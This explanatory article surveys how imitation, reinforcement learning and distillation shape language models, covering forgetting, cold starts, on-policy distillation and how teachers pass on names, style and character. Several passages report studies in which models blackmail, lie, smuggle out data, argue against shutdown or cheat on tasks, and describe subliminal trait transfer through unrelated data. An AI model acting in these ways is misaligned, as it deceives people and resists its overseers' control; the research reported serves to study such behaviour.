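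RL isn't strictly necessary to limit forgetting. SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting network's answers caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs matched RL. A developer can reduce forgetting by choosing text similar to what the student would write, or by mixing in old data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that SFT on new data alone eventually erases the old behaviour, but that if a tenth of the data is old, the trained model keeps a tenth of its probability on the old behaviour.

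Later work has weakened the claim that how far a model moves from its starting point on the new task determines how much it forgets. In small experiments for *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), SFT and on-policy distillation changed a model's output by almost exactly the same amount on one measure, but the SFT model retained 83 percent of its old performance and the distilled model 95 percent. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found severe forgetting under RL too when they trained models that accept images and text on a sequence of recent, varied tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They argue that earlier studies used tasks too old or too similar to show the problem, and that staying close to the starting model on a new task protects performance on an old task only if the two tasks are alike.

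A model can even lose skills during RL that it has just learned. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected the successful attempts from RL runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. A 3B Llama model learning to program finished with a pass@1 of 53.2 percent in the original order and 57.0 percent in the shuffled order. The gap in pass@64 was larger, at 71.2 percent against 77.6 percent. The original order gave a worse pass@1 in four of the six settings they tried. With the original order, the student reached higher peaks on individual problems but then lost more of what it had gained.

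A model can forget skills during RL because its training data changes as it learns. Once it solves a problem on every attempt, those attempts produce no update, so training no longer reinforces that skill while the model learns from other problems. A partly forgotten skill can return when the model starts making mistakes again. But if the success rate falls nearly to zero, the model no longer produces the successes RL needs to restore the skill. Shen and colleagues reduced this forgetting by storing old successes and mixing them into later training.

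It is unclear how much this matters to a frontier laboratory. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test frontier-scale models, and a model trained on a broad mixture of tasks has less to forget than one trained on chemistry alone.

### Too few successes to learn from

A model that has never had a skill faces the same obstacle as one that has lost it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $k$ attempts contains a success is $1-(1-p)^k$. The table applies this to groups of 16, the size used for DeepSeek-R1:

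| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Attempts needed per such group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,010 |
| 1% | 14.9% | about 110 |
| 10% | 81.5% | about 20 |

If attempts were as long as R1's mathematics examples, a model with a success rate of 0.1 percent would have to write about 6 million tokens for each group that produced an update. At 10 percent, it would need about 120,000.

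On a long task, a modest amount of imitation can give RL enough successes to reinforce. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the student gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. If imitation raises its accuracy to 80 percent per step, the chance becomes 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The student would still fail most of the time, so a test of single attempts might make the imitation look like a failure, even though RL would now have plenty of successes to work with.

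The objective itself isn't the obstacle. Many developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and Li and Liu give the ideal result of such training. If $p_0$ is the starting model's distribution and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then

$$q^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the model uses a correct method once in a thousand attempts and every other method fails. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the correct method by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the ideal model would use it 96 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the ideal model would use it only 13 percent of the time. Real training can't move toward either result until the model happens to try the method.

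A developer can make more attempts, but at a success rate of 0.1 percent, the same 81.5 percent chance of a success takes nearly 1,700 attempts per problem. Partial credit can also help, because a grader that rewards progress can distinguish between failed attempts. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends SFT first, then partial credit if the reward stays at zero. Developers can also begin with easier problems. All of these methods require some partial or easier successes. More practice is unlikely, for example, to supply a fact that the model needs but doesn't know and can't look up.

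An average success rate can exaggerate this difficulty, because it may combine many problems the model almost never solves with a few it often solves. RL can start with those few, and what the model learns from them may help it solve others. Strong base models also start with much higher success rates, which is how R1-Zero could begin RL without first imitating a teacher. But a model that succeeds 99 percent of the time gets a perfect score on 85 percent of groups of 16 attempts, and RL can't learn from those groups either. Practice works best on problems the model solves only some of the time, and imitation helps RL most when it brings hard problems into that range.

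## What does a student pick up from its teacher besides skill?

A teacher's answers contain its tone, formatting, reasoning habits and sometimes its name. SFT trains a student to reproduce the tokens that express these traits as strongly as the tokens that solve the problem. According to one influential view, SFT mostly teaches style.

### Format from a thousand examples

The view goes back to *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the largest LLaMA on only 1,000 prompts and responses and used no RL. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others. LIMA had no teacher model, but it was trained the same way as an imitator. Crowd workers compared answers to 300 new prompts and judged LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those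 of an equally large LLaMA trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. One of their smaller experiments supports this well. The fine-tuning data for their model, LIMA, contained no back-and-forth conversations. Adding 30 hand-written ones greatly improved its ability to hold a conversation, even though 30 examples contain too little information to teach much besides style.

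Zhou and colleagues' main evidence was weaker, because it came from raters, who are easily swayed by tone and layout. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that a model needs mostly cosmetic changes to do well on chat tests, so these tests reveal little about whether later training can improve reasoning. Training on R1's traces has since shown that it can. Zhou and colleagues were right that a small dataset can change a model's manner, but they didn't test whether the new manner makes the model worse at anything.

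### Reasoning in another model's style

In May 2026, a group of researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' answers to Alpaca's instructions, which are mostly ordinary chat requests. They used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four benchmarks that had almost nothing to do with the training data: MMLU, MATH-500, a set of olympiad problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

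Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up, but some students became much worse at MATH-500 and the olympiad problems. The effect varied widely between student-teacher pairs. A competition problem takes a long chain of reasoning, whereas an MMLU answer is a single token. Within MATH-500, the students lost most on the hardest problems. Removing the few simple mathematics questions from the training data made no difference.

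The teachers' weakness seems to explain only part of the students' loss of ability. Students lost more when the teacher was weaker, and they may have been copying its lower ability, since even chat answers give clues to how able the writer is. But Qwen models also lost ability when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were stronger than they were, and the overall trend predicted a substantial loss even from an equally able teacher. Much of that trend came from the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics and caused the largest losses as teachers.

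Another possibility is that text to which the student assigns low probability causes large, erratic updates. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is to the student, is $e$ raised to the average SFT loss per token. A perplexity of 3 means the student was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens. But the perplexity of the teacher's answers only weakly predicted how much a student lost. The teacher's lists of three-digit numbers had a higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less harm.

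SFT might also act like random noise in the weights. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mix of their own answers and a teacher's. The system prompt, instructions placed before the conversation, labeled the students' answers as mode A and the teacher's as mode B. The students lost ability only in mode B, whereas noise would have affected both modes.

The researchers concluded that a student adopts its teacher's style of reasoning but uses it badly. Qwen models normally write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, but they stopped after training on answers from an 8-billion-weight Llama model that seldom used it. RL had given the Qwen models a lot of practice reasoning in their own style but none in Llama's.

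If this is right, a damaged student still has most of its ability, and returning it to its old style should bring the ability back. The researchers tested this in several ways:

- They fine-tuned damaged students on chat answers the same models had written before the damage. These answers had nothing to do with the tests, but a small number usually restored most of the lost performance.
- They started a damaged Qwen model's solutions with text from the original Qwen. Its scores rose much faster than those of Llama models given the same openings, so the openings were not just giving away part of the solution.
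- They trained Qwen3 models on answers with reasoning switched off, then switched it on for the test. These models lost less, presumably because training had not touched the style of their reasoning.
- They put sample answers from the teacher in the prompt during training and removed them for the test, so that the student had less need to learn the style itself. This reduced the damage in a large Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, but did less for two others. Sample answers from a Qwen model never helped.

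The researchers thought each result weak alone but compelling together. Some of their other results suggest that style is not the whole explanation. When a damaged student made up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, the gap between it and the original model narrowed but did not close. RL restored lost ability only in some cases. The retraining test used only the small Llama as the teacher, so it doesn't show that the losses with Claude and GPT-5.5 as teachers had the same cause.

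De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested stronger teachers in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They had GPT-4.1 write answers that showed concern for animals, then had either GPT-4.1 or the student, a 4B Qwen model, rewrite them to make the reasons explicit. They did the same with answers in which an AI argues against being shut down. The student scored 73 to 74 percent on GPQA Diamond before training, 67 to 69 percent after training on its own rewrites, and 57 to 60 percent after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered the score no more than the student's own did.

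The damage was greater when the student assigned the text a lower probability, which fits the perplexity explanation better than the May results did. With only four writers to compare, the experiment can't separate the effect of improbable text from that of an unfamiliar style. The effect also varied by test. De la Fuente and Conmy found no clear difference between writers on MMLU, and the loss on mathematics problems was about the same for every writer.

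Their most informative experiment used a 32B Qwen model and 9,963 of Claude Opus's reasoning traces and answers, all written from the standpoint of a philosophy of impermanence. The philosophy was meant to make the model less likely to act out of self-interest. They measured this by averaging the rates at which it chose murder and smuggled out data in fictional scenarios. The table gives percentages, and some rows come from different testing sessions.

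| Further training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70 | 40–46 |
| Claude's philosophical answers | 48 | 2–3 |
| Qwen's own philosophical answers | 61 | 12 |
| Claude's philosophical answers, then Qwen's ordinary answers | 71 | 41 |
| the same two kinds of answer, mixed from the start | 69 | 4 |

Training on Claude's text nearly eliminated the harmful actions but lowered the student's GPQA score by 22 points. Part of the loss came from responses that never reached a final answer. In one version of the experiment, these made up about 29 percent of responses, compared with 2 percent before training. The student was also less accurate than the original model on the questions it did finish.

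Mixing 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to ordinary requests into the training data preserved almost all of its original ability. With Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests, the GPQA score was only 39 percent, so the extra data helped because Qwen had written it. Training on Qwen's answers afterwards also restored the score, but it removed nearly all of the new behaviour, so values learned from a few thousand examples can be easily lost.

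These results are consistent with the large gains from R1's traces. The damaged students had seen a modest number of examples on unrelated subjects, while R1's students practised the teacher's way of reasoning on hundreds of thousands of problems in the subjects they were tested on. Ren and colleagues' student, whose scores fell early in training and then rose above where they had started, may have moved from the first situation to the second. A laboratory that trains on a little of a rival's text could therefore end up with a worse model than one that trains on none or on a great deal.

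### Students with the wrong name

Some models identify themselves as a competitor's model. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists early cases, such as Google's Gemini-Pro, which identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin. In the March 2026 survey *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 36 of 102 models gave another model's name at least once. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". *Who do LLMs self identify as* found wrong names in about 8 percent of answers to short questions, mostly ChatGPT or Claude.

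Next-token training can teach a student to call itself by its teacher's name. If the teacher's text includes "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic", the student reduces its loss by giving "Claude" a high probability after "I'm". Nothing in the loss indicates that the name belongs to the teacher rather than the student.

A developer can search the data for the teacher's name and replace it, but the student may still use the name. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that next-token training teaches a model clusters of tokens that tend to occur together. A student that has learned Claude's favourite phrases may then produce the name associated with them, "Claude", which it knows from web pages in its pre-training data.

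Suppose Claude wrote a tenth of the assistant answers in a student's pre-training data, and a certain phrase occurs in 40 percent of Claude's answers but only 2 percent of the others. Seeing the phrase in an answer raises the probability that Claude wrote that answer from 10 percent to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.018), or 69 percent. If two independent answers by the same writer both contain the phrase, the probability is 98 percent. A student that has learned to use the phrase constantly is therefore writing text that, judging by its pre-training data, almost certainly comes from Claude.

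A wrong name is still weak evidence that a developer deliberately copied a particular model. The web contains a lot of AI-written text, so a model can learn another model's name in pre-training. In the March survey, even Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) measured how often models revealed another identity under prompts designed to draw one out. Phi-4 did not score highest, although Microsoft had designed it to learn from GPT's outputs.

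A model giving its right name is weak evidence too, because developers can quickly correct a wrong one. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July 2026. Three days later it gave its own name every time, and the paper suggests that Moonshot may have fixed the problem.

A teacher's style is harder to edit out of training data than its name. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked leading models to identify which laboratory's model had written a story, news article or opinion piece. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98 percent of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight laboratories, accuracy was at most 35 percent. The models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's, and the writing of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for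 GPT's. Desai and colleagues suggest imitation as a possible reason, but they didn't have the training data to check.

### Does the teacher's character come with its style?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) offers a theory that would explain both the names and the style. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and earlier AI systems. Later training picks out one of these, called the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way to that prompt.

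The theory explains some puzzling results. Models trained to write code with security flaws that users didn't ask for have later expressed a desire to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common as text, but someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The same training doesn't have this effect if the prompts ask for insecure code, because a helpful assistant would do as the user asked.

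If the theory is right, thousands of answers from one teacher would all be evidence of the same character, so a student could acquire traits that never appear in its training data. A laboratory's model trained on a rival model's answers about programming might also pick up some of the rival model's honesty, or its willingness to cheat.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a good test of this. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model, and collected responses from several teachers: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1, and the mixture of QwQ and R1 that Olmo had learned from. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set of responses and measured three behaviours: blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario, refusing to believe that the year was 2026, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly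 told the model it was wrong.

Whether students resorted to blackmail or were confused about the date depended on the teacher. Students of Gemini 3.1 Pro showed both behaviors, while students trained on Olmo's original data showed neither. The teacher made little difference to distress. The students were also less confused about the date than their teachers but resorted to blackmail more often. The researchers took this as evidence against the idea that a student learns a single quality of "Gemini-ness" that brings every trait with it.

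The researchers then looked for the responses that caused these traits. About 7 percent of the prompts had responses that mentioned a date. The student became confused about the date when only those responses came from Gemini and the rest came from Olmo's data, but not when the sources were swapped. Role-playing responses, about 5 percent of the total, showed the same pattern for blackmail. But deleting these prompts altogether had almost no effect on the traits, so the remaining responses must also have carried them. A developer who wants a rival model's skill without its character may have to replace part of the data with a different teacher's answers, because filtering out the bad examples is not enough.

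The teacher's reasoning may pass on more of its character than its answers do. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, student models showed more concern for animals when the training answers gave the reasons for that concern than when they gave the same advice for ordinary practical reasons. In a simpler experiment, models trained to put a box around the final answers to mathematics problems did so for only 10 percent of other questions. The rate was 95 percent when each training response also began with "I always put my final answer in" a box. But an irrelevant opening sentence also raised the rate, to 63 percent, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

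There is less evidence on refusals. Zhou and colleagues included only 13 harmful or offensive requests in LIMA's training data, each paired with a partial or full refusal, and the model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts. That suggests refusing is easy to teach by example, but it doesn't show that a student picks up a teacher's refusals from answers on other subjects.

The Kimi K3 researchers looked for a hidden Claude character in finished models by adding the line "You are Claude" to the prompt. With that line, the share of uncensored answers that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, gave on topics that China restricts rose from 17 to 85 percent, and it lied in 22 percent of test scenarios instead of 63 to 69 percent. But telling GLM that its developer was any Western company reduced censorship by a similar amount, and telling it that it was any kind of assistant reduced lying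 about as much. GLM also exaggerated Claude's style, writing "I appreciate" in 61 percent of its responses, compared with 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Kimi's behaviour hardly changed when the researchers told it that it was Claude. It almost never lied under any name, but neither did Claude or GPT-5.2, so its honesty doesn't suggest Claude's influence in particular. It used Claude's usual lead-in to a frank answer only about an eighth as often as Claude did. This seems to conflict with Desai and colleagues' finding that Kimi K3's prose resembles Claude's. Their study looked at stories and articles, while this comparison used a few hand-picked phrases in short replies, so Kimi may resemble Claude in some kinds of writing and not others.

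### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Traits can also pass from teacher to student through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any response that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student is then much more likely to answer "cat" when asked about its favourite animal.

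Cloud and colleagues found that this worked mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model, and gave a mathematical argument for why. A simplified version starts from shared weights $\theta_0$ and a small change $\Delta$ that gave the teacher its trait. For an input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. One step of training to reduce the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

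$$\delta = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\Delta \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The dot product can't be negative, whatever $x$ is, so the student never moves away from the change that gave the teacher its trait. Training on numbers can therefore move the student toward a preference for cats. The argument doesn't apply to a student that starts with different weights, because the difference between its outputs and the teacher's no longer comes from $\Delta$ alone.

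A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers called activations, and adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to them can shift the model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the cat prompt acted on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learned a similar one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the student's training numbers prevented almost all of the transfer. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the trait seldom passes between them.

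Later experiments have found some transfer between different base models, but it is usually much weaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 before training. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common. Among the small Pythia students whose preference rose above that of every control model, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. It was 6.0 points when they had the same starting weights but had seen their pre-training data in a different order, and 0.8 points when the weights and the order both differed.

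Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and that it depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training but in 13 percent without it, close to the 9 percent before training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it doesn't require LoRA.

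Students can pick up a teacher's preferences from text as well as from numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned a teacher's favourite animal from its faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Their preference for dolphins rose by about 18 points even when the text contradicted that preference. The experiment again used the same model as teacher and student. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary language, which happens much less easily with numbers.

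A student can even pick up a skill from its teacher's answers to general instructions. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters in words with 97.6 percent accuracy, then had it answer the general instructions in the Alpaca dataset. A copy without the counting training learned from those answers and improved at counting letters by 16.8 points, and by 32.5 points in a second version of the experiment. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.8 percent before training and 9.5 percent after.

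A laboratory that copies a rival almost always has a different base model, so its model is unlikely to pick up much through subliminal learning. The risk is greater within a single company, where one model may write training data for another built on the same base. Subliminal learning also can't easily explain Google DeepMind's results on blackmail and dates, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Those traits more likely passed through the content of the responses.

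### How much of a persona comes from RL

SFT seems to determine most of Gemini's character. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with base versions given only the SFT stage of their usual training. The SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones on ethical dilemmas, refusals and opportunities to cheat on a programming task. This surprised the researchers, who caution against assuming it holds for other companies' models.

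Some of those traits may still have come from RL. If the SFT data comes from an earlier model trained with RL, the new model can copy habits that RL produced. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest doing this deliberately, by giving a teacher a good trait, for example through RL, and then passing it on by SFT. RL can also produce habits without a teacher. R1-Zero, for example, learned to recheck its work. When a model or a person grades answers for tone, RL shapes the persona directly.

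Marks and colleagues are unsure how far later training only selects a persona. They describe an experiment in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. When the model had to continue the user's message, it wrote that the coin landed on the side for the pleasant task 88 percent of the time and on the side for the harmful one 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, its base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability. Later training had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's replies, though the experiment doesn't separate SFT from RL. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more RL could create goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character, as it does in programs that learn Go without human examples.

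The same uncertainty applies to skill. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, as one would expect if later training mostly draws out what a model already has. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain an ability they had lacked. The large gains from reasoning traces are also hard to explain as a change of persona.

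## How do developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning?

Developers of reasoning models usually alternate between the two methods. They start with a short round of SFT on worked examples, called a cold start, and then use RL to train the model on its own attempts. The improved model answers many questions, and the developers use its best answers for another round of SFT, often adding examples of other kinds of work. They then do more RL and can repeat the cycle. After the first round, much of what the model learns to imitate during SFT is behavior that came from earlier RL.

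### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first skipped the cold start and trained R1-Zero by RL alone. It ran the training for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each and used fixed rules to grade the attempts. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered.

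According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company then built R1 in four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. RL with the same kind of rules, plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language.
3. SFT on reasoning that the stage 2 model had produced, together with examples of writing and other general tasks. DeepSeek also trained R1's six students on these examples.
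4. RL on a broad mixture of tasks, with rules grading the reasoning problems and other models grading the rest.

The table shows R1-Zero and the model after each stage. IFEval measures instruction-following, and in AlpacaEval a model judges answers to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
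| Stage 1: cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Stage 2: RL | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Stage 3: SFT | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Stage 4: RL (finished R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The cold start produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. RL then recovered most of the difference. The finished R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and on a set of Chinese olympiad problems (78.8 against 88.1). The cold start and later stages seem to have done more to make R1 readable and widely useful than to raise the limit of its reasoning. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable traces.

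R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to reason without first imitating a teacher's traces. It doesn't show that a model can do so without ever having seen another model's text, because DeepSeek says that some of the web pages it collected for the base model's pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it didn't deliberately add synthetic data.

A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that a cold start, or fine-tuning on another model's text before RL, is convenient but not essential, and that the large gains come from RL. A developer without such text could have the model try each problem several times, fine-tune it on the correct attempts and repeat. This wastes some compute, but it can raise the success rate until ordinary RL works well. The researcher mentions a recent Microsoft model that learned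 to reason without other models' reasoning traces, but doubts that Microsoft could have removed every trace from its data, because the web now contains so many.

### Which cold start is best?

The cold start that scores highest before RL may not be the best one to continue training. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *PriFT*, where they compared ways of giving some tokens more weight than others during SFT, then trained the resulting models further with RL.

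One method, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. In the earlier example, where the response's three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the third token accounts for 72 percent of the loss in ordinary SFT but 30 percent with DFT's weights. Training therefore pushes the model less toward text unlike its own. But as training raises a token's probability, it also raises the token's weight, so the model can end up concentrating its probability on tokens that were already likely.

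PriFT avoids this feedback by taking the probabilities from a frozen copy of the starting model. One version, PriFT-prob, uses them directly as weights. The other, PriFT-mass, keeps a token if that token and all the less likely ones together have at least half of the total probability, and ignores it otherwise. If the candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it would keep either of the first two as a target and ignore the third.

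The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested it on five benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem:

| SFT method | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2 | 42.7 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 67.6 |

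DFT scored 13 points higher than ordinary SFT before RL but 3 points lower afterwards. Wang and colleagues think DFT leaves the model with fewer ways of solving a problem, so RL has fewer to reinforce. That is plausible, but a developer could not have predicted the reversal from pass@16, because DFT was also slightly ahead on that measure before RL.

The reversal may not be common. It didn't occur with a 1.5B model, where DFT led ordinary SFT before and after RL, and PriFT-mass had the best pass@1 throughout on both models. The comparison also lacks a run that skipped SFT, which would have been informative because ordinary SFT had lowered the 8B model's pass@1 from 29.9 to 23.2. The safest way to choose a cold start is to try a short RL run from each candidate.

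### Scoring every token

On-policy distillation combines RL's use of the student's own text with imitation's feedback on every token. The student writes a response, and the teacher model reads it and computes the probability that it would have given each token at that point. Training then reduces the reverse KL divergence, which is the divergence with the student's distribution first:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

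In the version Thinking Machines tested, each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, and it affects only that token. We can apply this to the earlier failed attempt at 17 × 24, which went 340 + 58 = 398. The probabilities below are invented, and each number counts as one token.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage in on-policy distillation | Advantage in group-relative RL |
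|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.46 | −0.58 |
| 58 (the error) | 0.30 | 0.001 | −5.70 | −0.58 |
| 398 (follows from the error) | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 | −0.58 |

RL lowers the probability of all three tokens equally, while on-policy distillation puts almost the whole penalty on the multiplication error. The final answer is wrong but gets no penalty, because 398 is the correct sum of 340 and 58. Thinking Machines saw the same pattern on a real trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student model treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The words that began the mistaken lines of reasoning got the largest penalties, and the wrong final answer got none.

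The teacher only has to process the student's text, which takes much less computation than generating a response. Training can also use unfinished responses, without waiting for a final answer. Thinking Machines says that if a developer's RL program already penalises drift from a reference model, the change can be a single line of code that replaces the reference model with the teacher.

But it has two limits. First, the teacher can score only what the student writes, so a student that never uses a method gets no feedback on it. Thinking Machines therefore starts with ordinary imitation, which can introduce new kinds of text. Second, a student that matches its teacher perfectly learns nothing more from this loss, even if the teacher is wrong.

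### How much computation it saves

The best-known figures come from Alibaba's Qwen3 report, and Thinking Machines reproduces them. All three rows describe an 8B model trained with the same kind of imitation, and the last two add further training.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Imitation, then RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
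| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores than RL with a tenth of the computing time. Thinking Machines then ran its own test on Qwen3-8B-Base. Imitating QwQ-32B's answers to 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60 percent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering about 77,000 prompts, raised this to 70 percent. Extrapolating from its imitation results, the company estimated that imitation alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used 9 times less computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times less if they had to be generated.

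The saving over imitation depends on an extrapolation, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that progress could have stalled before 2 million prompts. The saving over RL is better supported, but the figures exclude the cost of training the teacher. As in DeepSeek's comparison of imitation with RL on a 32B model, the student received abilities that someone had already paid to develop. On-policy distillation passes those abilities on very cheaply, but a laboratory at the frontier still has to create them.

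The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. Thinking Machines had planned to use Qwen3-32B but got slightly better results from Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size as the student. (It still counted the cost as if it had used the larger one.)

### Merging specialists

In 2026, several laboratories began using on-policy distillation to combine models they had trained themselves. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that when a developer trains one model with RL on mathematics, then programming, then agent tasks, each stage tends to damage what the model learned in the previous one. To avoid this, developers make several copies of one model, train each with RL in a single field, and use these specialists as teachers for one student. The student writes responses in every field, and the specialists score its tokens.

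DeepSeek-V4 was trained with this recipe. Xiaomi named it multi-teacher on-policy distillation in the MiMo-V2-Flash paper, and Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. After several rounds of RL, GLM-5's developers applied the same idea by using an earlier version of the model as a teacher to restore abilities that later rounds had weakened.

These teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model, so they share its vocabulary and much of its style. This avoids many of the problems that students have with an unfamiliar teacher. The specialists gain their abilities through RL, and imitation is used here only to combine those abilities in one model.

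### A model as its own teacher

A model can also act as its own teacher if it gets extra information. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question and an example of a good response, and asked it to answer in its own words. The model with the example served as the teacher, and the same model without it was the student. The student wrote an answer, and training moved its token probabilities toward the teacher's.

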